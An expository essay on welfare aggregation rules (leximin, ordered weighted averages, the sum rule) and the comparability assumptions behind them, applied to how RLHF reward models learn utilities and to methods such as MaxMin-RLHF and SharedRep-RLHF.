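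d'Aspremont and Gevers also prove a second characterisation, which derives this priority from weaker axioms. It keeps independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, and adds three more:

- Ordinal level comparability.
- Separability: the level of a person who is equally well off in every option doesn't affect the ranking.
- Minimal equity: the rule is not leximax, the mirror image of leximin, which starts from the best-off person and works down.

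A two-person example shows how the proof works. One conflict is between x = (1, 5) and y = (2, 3), and another is between (1, 1000) and (1.001, 1.002). Some increasing function maps 1, 2, 3 and 5 to 1, 1.001, 1.002 and 1000, so ordinal level comparability requires the same verdict in both conflicts. The verdict must also be the same in every other conflict where one person is worse off than the other in both alternatives. The argument that ruled out ties in the proof of dictatorship also rules them out here. So either the worse-off person wins every such conflict or the better-off person does, and minimal equity rules out the second possibility.

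Leximin's extremism here comes from limited information about utilities. A moderate rule would let one person's large loss outweigh another's tiny gain, but when only utility levels are comparable, the sizes of gains and losses cannot be compared between people.

None of the six axioms is idle. For each one, some other rule satisfies the remaining five.

| Axiom given up | A rule that satisfies the rest |
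|---|---|
| Independence | The Borda count |
| Anonymity | Follow Ana's preferences and use Ben's, then the next person's, to break ties |
| Strong Pareto | Antileximax, which prefers the outcome whose best-off person has the lower level, then compares the second best-off, and so on |
| Ordinal level comparability | The sum rule |
| Separability | Compare the second-lowest levels first, then the lowest, then the others |
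| Minimal equity | Leximax |

Antileximax comes from Gravel and colleagues, who show that it replaces leximin if a fall in somebody's number counts as an improvement, as when the numbers measure waste that people have to accept. Under the rule in the separability row, the ranking of x and y can depend on the level of a third person who has the same level in both, which is what the axiom prevents. If the third person's level is 0, the second-lowest levels are 1 in x and 2 in y, so y wins. If it is 10, the second-lowest levels are 5 in x and 3 in y, so x wins.

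### Continuity leaves a single rank

A ranking is continuous if, whenever a sequence of utility lists approaches a limit and every list in the sequence is at least as good as a fixed list z, the limit is also at least as good as z, and likewise for "at most as good". Leximin is not continuous. It ranks (1 + ε, 1 + 2ε) above (1, 5) for every positive ε, but it ranks their limit as ε approaches 0, which is (1, 1), below (1, 5).

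Few rules satisfy both continuity and level comparability, a result that goes back to Gevers (1979) and Kevin Roberts (1980). Blackorby and Bossert (2004) state it exactly in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. A ranking of utility lists satisfies anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity and ordinal level comparability if and only if it compares outcomes by rₖ alone, for some fixed rank k. Maximin is the case k = 1. With an odd number of people, ranking outcomes by the median person's utility also qualifies.

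In his later survey, Roberts states the result without continuity, saying that welfare is associated with the utility level at one position. Taken literally, this would exclude leximin, even though leximin satisfies every condition he lists. Leximin follows the lowest rank whenever the lowest levels differ, but compares the other ranks when they are equal. Continuity rules out such tie-breaks, but strong Pareto then fails, since maximin treats (1, 1) and (1, 5) as equally good.

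The accounts also differ on how to get from a rule that follows some single rank to one that follows the lowest rank. Roberts adds a condition that people with lower utility get at least as much weight as those with higher utility, which selects the worst-off position. Blackorby and Bossert's minimal equity condition is weaker and excludes only the rule that follows the best-off person, so it still allows the median rule.

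Every OWA is continuous and anonymous and satisfies weak Pareto, so by the single-rank theorem, an OWA that gives weight to more than one rank can't satisfy ordinal level comparability. For any such OWA, some common increasing transformation changes the ranking of some pair of outcomes, as the square root did with weights 0.6 and 0.4.

### The separability that OWAs give up

Robert Deschamps and Gevers found in 1978 that allowing comparisons of both levels and differences isn't enough to permit OWAs if separability is still required. Blackorby and Bossert state the theorem for at least three people and a ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity, separability and cardinal full comparability. Such a ranking is either leximin or weakly utilitarian, meaning that it prefers the larger sum whenever the sums differ. Adding continuity leaves only the sum rule, a result they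 credit to Eric Maskin.

An OWA with positive, unequal weights satisfies all the other conditions, so it must violate separability. For an example, we can use Buchak's weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 and add to x and y a third person whose level is the same in both.

| Third person's level | OWA of x | OWA of y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | y |
| 10 | 3.33 | 3.22 | x |
| 100 | 13.33 | 13.22 | x |

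When the third person is at the bottom, the other two occupy the second and third ranks, and a unit for the lower of them is worth three for the higher. When the third person is at the top, the other two occupy the first and second ranks, and a unit for the lower is worth only five thirds for the higher. Since the better-off of the two loses twice what the worse-off gains, the change raises the weighted average in the first case and lowers it in the second. Raising the third person's utility from 10 to 100 doesn't affect this result, because the ranking stays the same.

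OWAs keep a weaker form of separability. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers require independence from unaffected people only among utility lists that rank everybody in the same order. They combine this condition with cardinal full comparability, continuity, anonymity, strong Pareto and the Pigou–Dalton principle. With at least three people, they report, the rules that satisfy all of these are exactly those that add up sorted utilities with positive weights that never increase from the worst off to the best off. These are the OWAs with positive weights, plus the sum rule, which has equal weights.

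A second route, which d'Aspremont and Gevers adapt from Weymark, replaces the separability condition with a restricted freedom to move people's zeros. For example, adding 0 to the lowest level, 1 to the middle one and 2 to the highest in both outcomes keeps the levels in the same order and raises both scores by the same amount. With continuity, weak Pareto and anonymity, invariance under all such changes and under changes of the common unit yields a weighted sum of the sorted utilities. The Pigou–Dalton principle then requires that the weights not increase from the lowest level to the highest. An OWA therefore uses levels to sort people, then sums their utilities with fixed weights.

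Giving up even ordered separability admits many more rules. One of them subtracts half the standard deviation from the average. Its rankings don't change when everyone's zero and unit change in the same way, but it isn't an OWA. With three people, it scores (0, 6, 8) at 2.97 and (2, 3, 8) at 3.02. If the unaffected third person has 60 instead of 8, the scores become 8.51 and 8.11, so the ranking reverses even though the order of the people from worst off to best off stays the same. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a large family of such rules, which take the smallest weighted average over some set of weights, and they call the result "an embarrassment of riches".

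Whether an OWA's violation matters depends on why people want priority for the worse off. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) find it unreasonable for unconcerned individuals to influence the choice. If Mira and Tom are choosing a temperature and the heating makes no difference to Lena, it does seem odd to ask first how well off she is. A defender of OWAs can reply that priority depends on a person's place in the whole group, and that Lena's level helps to determine Mira's place. This reply is consistent, but it means a system's designer has to decide who belongs to the group, even among people the decision doesn't affect.

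### Leximin and the sum rule need different things

d’Aspremont and Gevers set leximin and the sum rule side by side. Both satisfy independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity. They differ only in the invariance condition, which is ordinal level comparability for leximin and cardinal unit comparability for the sum rule. With the second of these, independence, strong Pareto and anonymity are enough to single out the sum rule.

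The proof is adapted from the mathematician John Milnor. The utility lists (1, 5) and (2, 4) have the same sum. Under cardinal unit comparability, each person's zero is arbitrary, so we can subtract 1 from the first person's utilities and 4 from the second's without changing how the lists rank. The lists become (0, 1) and (1, 0), which differ only in who has which number, so they tie by anonymity. The original lists must tie too. Longer lists with equal sums need more rounds of sorting and subtracting, but they also tie. Strong Pareto then ranks a list with a larger sum higher.

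The sum rule's indifference to distribution also comes from a limit on information. Without comparable levels, we cannot say that (2, 4) is more equal than (1, 5). Each rule's most criticised feature arises because its invariance condition rules out one kind of comparison. Someone who can compare both levels and differences has no informational reason to accept either feature.

As the levels 1, 2 and 4 showed earlier, the sum rule needs the ratios of gains and losses, not just their ranking. Roberts proves that if a rule may use only the ranking of gains and losses between the two options being compared, and must also meet Arrow's other conditions, it can only add up the utilities of two chosen people and ignore everybody else. Other options can supply the missing ratios. Suppose that one person gains and two others lose. If a third option divides the gain into two steps, one of which equals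 the first loss, we can compare the other step with the second loss. The usual sum rule relies on numbers already built this way.

D'Aspremont and Gevers reject the argument that leximin is the better choice when information is hard to collect, since it needs only levels. Once comparisons between people are allowed, they write, "informational cost differentials are illusory", and cardinal full comparability becomes the only natural condition. They give little argument for this claim, and it is not obvious, since people often feel able to say that one person is worse off than another without being able to say by how much.

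### Whether comparable levels make differences comparable

Yew-Kwang Ng's *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* (1984) argues that, under "some very general conditions", anyone who can compare utility levels between people in general can also compare differences, given suitable scaling. If so, anyone with enough information for leximin, which relies on levels alone, could also use an OWA or the sum rule. Jean-Yves Jaffray denied in a 1985 comment that level comparability implies difference comparability, and Ng (1989) replied.

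Levels alone are enough to settle some comparisons of differences. If we again take the numbers for Ana and Ben at face value, then from a to d Ana rises from 0 to 10 and Ben falls from 10 to 0, so her gain equals his loss on any common scale. If one person's change had covered only part of the range of the other's, it would have been smaller on any common scale. But from b to c, Ana rises from 6 to 8 and Ben falls from 5 to 4. These ranges don't overlap, so levels alone don't settle which change is larger. If we lower the number for level 4 to 1 and leave the other numbers alone, the extended ordering of the ten positions stays the same, but Ben's loss grows from 1 to 4 and exceeds Ana's gain of 2.

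Adding more positions does not by itself determine the size of the differences between levels. Even if there were a possible life at every level between 0 and 10, an increasing function could stretch one part of the scale and compress another without changing any comparison of levels. Ng's conclusion therefore needs some structure besides the ordering, and whether the conclusion holds depends on what that structure is.

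One candidate comes from measurement theory. Suppose that a warm room and free time make separate contributions to Ana's welfare, which add up. Suppose also that she is equally well off in these cases:

- a warm room with 2 free hours, or a cool room with 4
- a warm room with 4 free hours, or a cool room with 7.

The first equality makes warmth worth as much as going from 2 free hours to 4, and the second makes it worth as much as going from 4 to 7. So in a cool room, her rise from 2 hours to 4 equals her rise from 4 to 7, although they cover different parts of the scale. With enough grades of warmth and free time, we can mark off the whole scale in equal steps. Ben's levels lie on the same scale, so the steps also measure his gains and losses. The richness assumption is that every step in one component has a matching step in the other.

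The weak point is the assumption that the contributions add up. On that assumption, Ana's levels in a cool room can be numbered 0, 1 and 2 for 2, 4 and 7 free hours. If the contributions multiply instead, the same equalities are consistent with levels of 1, 2 and 4, where the second rise is twice the first. Both sets of numbers order the positions in the same way, so preferring the additive version requires a judgement about differences in welfare that doesn't come from the levels.

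Ng had earlier supported another way of finding a unit, which was to count the smallest differences a person can notice. In *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, d'Aspremont (1985) reports Ng's argument that thresholds for various feelings are almost the same between people. He counters with an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. One voter divides all candidates into those for and those against a single cause, and so distinguishes one step between the two who are available, while another voter distinguishes 99 steps between the same two. We cannot infer from these counts which voter cares more. This unit also depends on an extra assumption, that a just noticeable difference is worth the same to everybody.

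Part of the dispute may be about definitions. *On intra- and interpersonal utility comparisons* shows that the meaning of a comparability assumption can depend on whether it is stated as a list of meaningful statements or as a class of admissible transformations. If level comparability means that every common increasing transformation is admissible, comparing Ana's gain with Ben's loss from b to c is meaningless by definition, and Ng's implication fails. If it means only that statements about who is better off are meaningful, statements about differences may be meaningful too, but someone has to give grounds for them.

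Leximin still requires less than an OWA under the first definition, but in practice it may not under the second. A person who can really place Ana's and Ben's possible lives in one ordering probably knows enough about warmth, free time and the rest to judge many differences as well. A program given only the merged ordering lacks that information. It can apply leximin, but any OWA it computes will depend on how somebody chose to number the positions.

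## What learning from choices reveals about a person's utility

An AI system usually starts with choices, each made by one person between two options, and rarely with a single ordering that merges Ana's positions with Ben's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them, which is a function that gives every response a number. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The reward model's numbers are learned utilities. A program can sort them from lowest to highest, but whether the lowest belongs to the worst-off person depends on what the choices determine.

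### From a choice rate to a utility gap

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person with utilities u(x) and u(y) picks x over y with probability

P = σ(u(x) − u(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function σ turns a utility gap of 0 into a choice rate of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 into 73 per cent, a gap of 2 into 88 per cent and a gap of 4 into 98 per cent.

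Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace the formula to random errors. Suppose a person's impression of each option is its utility plus an error, and the person picks the option that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail) with scale t, the choice probability is σ((u(x) − u(y))/t), where t is the person's choice noise. Sun and colleagues remark that such constants "can be further absorbed in the utility values", and reward modelling normally does this.

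A program that fits the Bradley–Terry model looks for numbers r that reproduce the observed choice rates. With unlimited data it finds

r(x) − r(y) = ln(P/(1 − P)) = (u(x) − u(y))/t,

and therefore r(x) = u(x)/t + c, where the constant c cancels from every difference. The table shows what happens to a utility gap of 2, and compares it with a gap of 1.

| Person | Utility gap | Choice noise | Picks x | Learned gap |
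|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 88% | 2 |
| Ben, if he chooses less consistently | 2 | 2 | 73% | 1 |
| Ben, if he cares half as much | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 |

We cannot use Ben's choices to distinguish the last two rows. Adding more options doesn't help, because doubling the noise in his choices halves every utility gap we learn for him. His choices may be noisy only because he is tired or reads quickly, but he will look like someone who cares less.

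This can change a decision even under the sum rule. Suppose the numbers in the five-option example are Ana's and Ben's actual utilities, and Ana's noise is 1 and Ben's is 3. Her learned utilities are still 0, 6, 8, 10 and 10, but his shrink to 3.3, 1.7, 1.3, 0 and 0. The sum rule would pick c if their noise were equal, but now d and e, Ben's two worst options, tie for first because his choices are noisier than hers.

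Disagreement within a group has the same effect. In one derivation by Sun and colleagues, each annotator has a fixed bias and chooses without randomness, so the choice rate varies only because biases differ between annotators. A rate of 88 per cent is then the share of annotators who choose an option, not the strength of anyone's preference. Suppose that nine tenths of a group prefer x by 4 and one tenth prefer y by 4, all with noise 1. The group picks x 89 per cent of the time, and its learned gap is about 2. If everyone preferred x by 4, the learned gap would be 4. A system that fits one reward model per group will therefore understate how much the choice matters to the members of a divided group.

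### A separate zero for each person and each prompt

Like choices among lotteries, pairwise choices don't determine the zero point of each person's utility. With language models, annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt (the text a user types in), so adding a different constant to the utilities for each prompt wouldn't change the predicted choices either. Suppose that Ben compares two recipes and later compares two explanations of a tax form. If the learned utilities are 0 and 2 for the recipes, then 0 and 1 for the explanations fit his choices as well as 7 and 8 do. We can therefore learn which recipe he prefers, and how strongly relative to the noise in his choices, but not whether he is better off with the recipes or with the explanations.

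In practice, one neural network has to cover all the prompts because the data are so sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison. The network predicts the response's utility from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. These predictions fix a constant for each prompt, but that constant depends on the network's form and training because the choices provide no information about it.

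Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt and argue for comparisons across prompts. These would relate Ben's utilities for recipes to his utilities for tax explanations, leaving only one constant undetermined for him. Comparing his utility with Ana's would still require a judgement of extended sympathy.

If everyone's choices are equally noisy, they determine each person's utility uᵢ up to a transformation αuᵢ + βᵢ, where α is the same for everyone. This is cardinal unit comparability, and it is enough for the sum rule. If noise can differ between people, each person also has a separate unit, and Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem applies. In both cases each βᵢ is arbitrary, so leximin and OWAs cannot order people from worst off to best off. Evidence other than choices would be needed to compare levels and to support the assumption of equal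 noise.

Some reward models provide even less information about utility. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since its purpose is to find the best one, and they propose training an ordinary classifier instead of a Bradley–Terry model. This argument is sound for a single user, but with several users, a model that is correct only up to a separate increasing function for each user gives ordinal non-comparability, so the sum rule cannot be meaningfully applied either.

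### Maximin over learned utilities

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless applies maximin to learned utilities, to stop RLHF from serving only the majority. A single reward model trained on two groups in a ratio of ten to one correctly predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than random guessing.

Their method first sorts annotators into groups. It assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts that annotator's choices, refits each model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. It then looks for a language model π that maximises

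min over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is the response that the language model π generates, and r_g is the reward model of group g. KL measures how far π has moved from the original language model π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. In each round, the algorithm computes every group's average reward, picks the group with the lowest, and updates π to raise that group's reward.

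For the larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. It followed instructions such as choosing the response that a primary-school pupil could easily understand, or the one that only a doctoral student in the field could. The procedure sorted all the simulated users into the right groups by the fourth round. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's instruction, preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

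| What the group wants | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for a young pupil | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Only for a doctoral student | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Very informative | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly and funny | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The second group in each pair is the minority in the last column. MaxMin-RLHF trained on groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, where the gains range from under 1 point to 8. With 50 test prompts, the smaller gains are weak evidence, but all six groups did at least slightly better than under a single reward model.

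These results don't test whether the algorithm found the worst-off group. A win rate compares two responses for one group, so it doesn't depend on where that group's zero lies, but the algorithm's choice of the lowest reward does. If we add 10 to every output of one group's reward model, that model predicts the same choices and has the same training loss, but the other group may now have the lowest reward in every round, in which case the algorithm would train the language model for that other group alone.

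Chakraborty and colleagues describe no step that centres or rescales the groups' rewards before the algorithm compares them, so each reward's zero point must come from the details of its network. If a reward model's last step adds a constant to its output, that constant cancels from the training loss. The choices therefore don't affect it, and it stays near its starting value or drifts towards zero if training shrinks all parameters. Without such a constant, the zero point depends on the embedding and the starting weights. A developer could add a normalisation step, and Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* discusses reward normalisation in its reconstruction of an early OpenAI system. But with several groups, this step affects who counts as worst off, so it needs to be justified as a comparison between people.

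Each group's unit of utility comes from the noise in its choices. Assuming that this noise is equal across groups is more reasonable here than it would be for real people, since one model, GPT-4, simulated everybody. But GPT-4 may still judge which of two responses is shorter more consistently than which is funnier.

### Borrowing data across groups

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, address a different weakness of the method, namely that a small minority supplies little data for a separate reward model. In their replication of MaxMin-RLHF with film reviews, the minority did roughly as well as the majority only once its share reached about 20 per cent. They give the groups a shared layer in the reward model. Group g's reward is the product of the embedding φ(x, y) with a weight vector Bw_g. All groups share the matrix B, and each has its own w_g, whose entries are non-negative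 and sum to one.

One task was to continue film reviews. The majority valued brevity, while the minority gave 70 per cent of the weight to positive sentiment and 30 per cent to brevity. The other task was to solve school mathematics problems. Both groups cared somewhat about correctness, but the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The researchers used a formula to score each response for each group, then simulated choices from these scores. The table shows the minority's average score after training.

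| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped the minority at every share of the data tested in the review task, and at shares up to 10 per cent in mathematics. Above 10 per cent in mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF's results in mathematics are erratic. When the minority's share of the data rose from 1 to 5 per cent, the minority's score fell from 0.239 to 0.137 and the majority's rose from 0.405 to 0.687. An arbitrary zero that made the majority look worst off in the 5 per cent run would produce this pattern, but ordinary variation between training runs might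 too.

The minority also does not always have the lower score. In the review task, MaxMin-RLHF left the majority with the lower score at all four shares. At a share of 1 per cent, for example, the majority scored 0.445 and the minority 0.590. If these scores are comparable between groups, the majority was the worst-off group in that task.

The reason for the improvement is less clear than the theory suggests. All the reported experiments have two groups and a matrix B with at least two columns, so one column can hold the first group's weight vector and another the second's. The shared layer then allows every pair of reward functions that two separate linear models of the same maximum size would allow. This makes it hard to see how the minority's error could shrink with the size of the whole dataset, as Mukherjee and colleagues claim to prove. The gain more probably comes from how a network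 with a shared layer behaves in training.

The same applies to the unit. Requiring the group weights to sum to one does not normalise it, because each column of B can still be as long as that group's learned gaps require, and a noisier group gets a shorter column.

On the zero point, the 2025 preprint justifies the linear reward on grounds of clarity and common practice. In the conference version, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge that choices identify each group's reward only up to a group-specific constant, but say that the linear form restricts rewards enough "to make cross-group comparisons well defined". This is correct in a narrow sense if the embeddings vary enough, because a linear function with no added constant then has a definite value for every response. But that value depends on the embedding's origin, as an example with two features shows. One group cares only about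 the first feature and the other only about the second.

| Response | Features | First group | Second group | Lowest | Second feature minus 3 | Second group | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3, 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| y | 1, 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximin ranks x above y with the original features and y above x after the shift. The shift leaves each person's utility differences between options unchanged, so both versions predict the same choices. The linear form makes utility levels comparable across people by setting everyone's utility to zero at the embedding's origin, but nobody chose that origin to represent a level of welfare.

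Mukherjee and colleagues also state a lemma for identifying the worst-off group without using reward levels. Each group has a distribution in which a response's probability is proportional to its probability under the original language model times exp(r/β). According to the lemma, the worst-off group is the one whose distribution has the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread probability. The lemma is stated for any set of reward functions, but it can't be true that generally. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards multiplies all its terms by the same factor, so its entropy doesn't change, but the group may no longer have the lowest reward. The proof of how much data the method needs to find the worst-off group relies on this lemma.

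If a designer used entropy as the criterion anyway, choice noise would determine who gets priority. Ana and Ben both had a real gap of 2, but Ben chose less consistently, so his learned gap is 1 while Ana's is 2. With β = 1 and two responses that are equally likely under the original model, the entropy is 0.37 for Ana and 0.58 for Ben, so Ben would count as worse off only because his choices were noisier.

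A last experiment used dialogues from a public dataset on helpful and harmless answers. One pretrained reward model scored helpfulness and another scored harmlessness. The minority's score was helpfulness alone, while the majority's was 0.3 times helpfulness plus 0.7 times harmlessness. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude from the average scores that the majority was worst off. With a minority share of 1 per cent, MaxMin-RLHF left the majority at −0.119 and the minority at −0.038. If the harmlessness model had scored every answer 0.2 higher, every simulated choice would have been the same, but the majority's average would have been 0.021 and the minority would have counted as worst off.

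### How much a few comparisons reveal

So far we have mostly assumed unlimited choices. Suppose instead that Ana compares the same two responses a hundred times and picks x in 88 of them. A 95 per cent confidence interval for her learned gap runs from about 1.4 to 2.6. If she makes only ten comparisons and picks x every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite, although a gap of 2 would produce this record more than a quarter of the time. Strong preferences are the hardest to measure because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps. A person whose choices had no noise would reveal only an ordering, so we need noise to infer the size of a gap from choices, even though it also leaves the unit uncertain.

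Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much this matters when many people each make few comparisons. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same choice noise, t = 1/β. (Their β is unrelated to the penalty in MaxMin-RLHF.) They measure a method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

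If each person makes only one comparison, some distortion is unavoidable, even with infinitely many people. For example, with two options and β = 5, consider a population where about 20 per cent of people prefer x by the maximum gap of 1 and the rest prefer y by 0.1. The first group picks x 99 per cent of the time and the second 38 per cent, so x is chosen 50 per cent of the time overall. In a second population, with x and y swapped, the overall rate is also 50 per cent. Average utility is about 0.12 higher for x in the first population and about 0.12 higher for y in the second, but a single choice from each person gives the same data in both.

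Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

on some population. For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so a method may achieve only 40 per cent of the possible average utility. An alternative to RLHF called Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats by majority, essentially attains the bound. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about β. If it must also stay close to the original language model, its distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no bound at all under some ways of choosing the pairs to compare.

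Several comparisons per person help only if the method uses them to distinguish people. The lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning, which pool everybody's comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF tracks who made each choice and uses this to sort annotators into groups. This requires enough choices from each annotator to reveal a pattern, so it could not sort people using one anonymous choice from each.

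Gölz and colleagues observe that, with many comparisons from each person, the Bradley–Terry fit would recover that person's utilities up to an additive shift, and one could then choose the option with the highest average utility. This assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, which gives their utilities a common unit. The unknown shifts don't affect which option has the highest average, but they can affect which has the highest minimum. Limiting utilities to the interval from 0 to 1 narrows the possible shifts, but a person whose utilities span only 0.4 could still have a lowest utility anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

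### What asking for numbers adds

Gölz and colleagues mention an earlier model by Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia in which one vote per person is enough to estimate total utility, because each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility. Pairwise choices lack this property because the logistic curve is not a straight line, but numerical ratings can have it. If people in the two populations above rate both options out of ten, and their ratings are ten times their utilities, then x leads by 1.2 points on average in the first population and y leads by 1.2 points in the second. The ratings therefore distinguish the two populations, which one choice per person cannot do.

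Noise also affects ratings and choices differently. If Ben's ratings scatter around his real opinion, repeated ratings average out to a gap of 2, whereas the gap inferred from his choices shrinks to 1. But ratings still have a hidden unit. Someone who only gives ratings between 4 and 7 will seem to care less than someone who uses the whole scale, even if both are perfectly consistent.

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained a language model directly on the exact scores, instead of on reward models fitted to choices, which gives a rough idea of how much exact numbers help. In the review task, this model reached 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority, while SharedRep-RLHF at a minority share of 20 per cent reached 0.725 and 0.750. In mathematics, it reached 0.415 for the minority, while the best result from choices was 0.317. These gaps are probably an upper limit on what ratings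 could add, because no real person scores every response without error. Part of the gain may also come from the zero and the unit, which the researchers built into the score formulas. Human ratings lack both, as Mira's and Tom's ratings of the heating did.

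## How the zero and the unit decide who is worst off

In the five-option example, we first change a zero while keeping the units fixed, then change a unit while keeping the zeros fixed. For the first change, we assume that Ana's and Ben's utilities are already measured in a common unit.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, show how a common unit could arise without a common zero. They look for a change that adds the same amount to a person's utility whatever the circumstances. In their simplest case, utility is the quantity of one good plus a personal function of everything else, so t more units of the good always add t. If the same change does this for everyone, it provides a shared unit, but each person's utility still contains an unknown constant. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies on such comparisons, and otherwise satisfies Arrow's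 axioms, must use the sum rule. A planner who prefers leximin or an OWA needs another source for the constants.

### Moving Ben's zero

The table uses everyone's utilities divided by 10, with a relative shift s then added to Ben's. One number is enough for both zeros because adding the same amount to both people's utilities doesn't change how leximin, an OWA or the sum rule ranks the options. The last four columns give the lowest level in each option and the person who has it.

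| Option | Ana | Ben | s = −0.7 | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 + s | 0, Ana | 0, Ana | 0, Ana | 0, Ana |
| b | 0.6 | 0.5 + s | −0.2, Ben | 0.5, Ben | 0.6, Ana | 0.6, Ana |
| c | 0.8 | 0.4 + s | −0.3, Ben | 0.4, Ben | 0.8, Ana | 0.8, Ana |
| d and e | 1 | s | −0.7, Ben | 0, Ben | 0.5, Ben | 0.9, Ben |
| Leximin picks | | | a | b | c | d or e |

Ben would make the same choices in all four columns, including choices among lotteries, yet leximin picks a different option in each.

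Leximin picks a for every s below −0.5, because Ben's level in b, 0.5 + s, is then below Ana's level of 0 in a. At s = −0.5 the lowest level is 0 in both options, and leximin picks b because its second-lowest level is higher, 0.6 against 0.5. It continues to pick b until s reaches 0.2, where Ana's level in b and Ben's level in c are both 0.6. Leximin then picks c, whose second-lowest level is 0.8, against 0.7 in b. It picks c up to and including s = 0.8, where Ana's level in c equals Ben's in d. Above 0.8, it picks d or e.

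Each switch comes from comparing Ana's level in one option with Ben's in another. A change in who is worse off within an option need not affect the choice. For example, Ana replaces Ben as the worse-off person in b at s = 0.1, but b stays first until s = 0.2. Ben is worse off in every option when s is below −1, and Ana is when s is above 1. In those ranges, the worse-off person's preferences determine the whole ranking.

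The sum rule gives a, d and e a score of 1 + s, b a score of 1.1 + s and c a score of 1.2 + s, so it picks c for every s.

### Free zeros can justify any efficient option

An option is Pareto-efficient if no alternative makes somebody better off without making anybody worse off. All five options are efficient, and some value of s puts each of them first under leximin, with d and e tied. The same is possible for any number of people and any set of options. To see why, let x* be an efficient option and measure everybody's utility from there:

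vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(x*).

Everybody's level in x* is now 0. If somebody is worse off in an alternative y than in x*, the lowest level in y is below 0, so leximin ranks x* higher. If nobody is worse off in y, nobody is better off either, because x* is efficient. Everybody is then indifferent between x* and y, so the two tie. Leximin therefore selects x*, together with any options that everybody considers equally good.

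With the zeros at c, for instance, Ana's and Ben's levels are −0.8 and 0.6 in a, −0.2 and 0.1 in b, and 0.2 and −0.4 in both d and e. Only c, where both levels are 0, gives neither person a negative level. Setting the zeros at a, b, c or d corresponds to s = −1, 0.1, 0.4 or 1 respectively, and each value lies in the range where leximin picks the option at which the zeros are set.

This result is familiar in multicriteria optimisation, where one decision-maker weighs several goals. The reference point method asks the decision-maker for a target on each goal and measures every option from these targets. Ogryczak proves in *The Reference Point Method with Lexicographic Min-Ordering of Individual Achievements* that if the targets are the values of any efficient solution, leximin selects that solution. He also proves that leximin selects only efficient solutions, whatever the targets are. So if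 the zeros can be set freely, as these targets can, leximin can select any Pareto-efficient option and no others.

Ogryczak calls this controllability and counts it as an advantage because the targets reflect what the decision-maker wants, but it is a serious weakness when the numbers describe different people. A designer who favours d can measure Ana's and Ben's gains and losses relative to d, apply leximin correctly and present d as the option that protects the worse off.

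The proof covers one set of options at a time. If Ana and Ben keep the same zeros across many decisions, this limits the designer somewhat, because a shift that justifies d in one decision may have unwelcome results in another. The limit does not apply to reward models that learn only from comparisons within a prompt, because the constants added to their rewards can be chosen separately for each prompt. A designer could pick one efficient response for each prompt and find constants that make leximin select them all.

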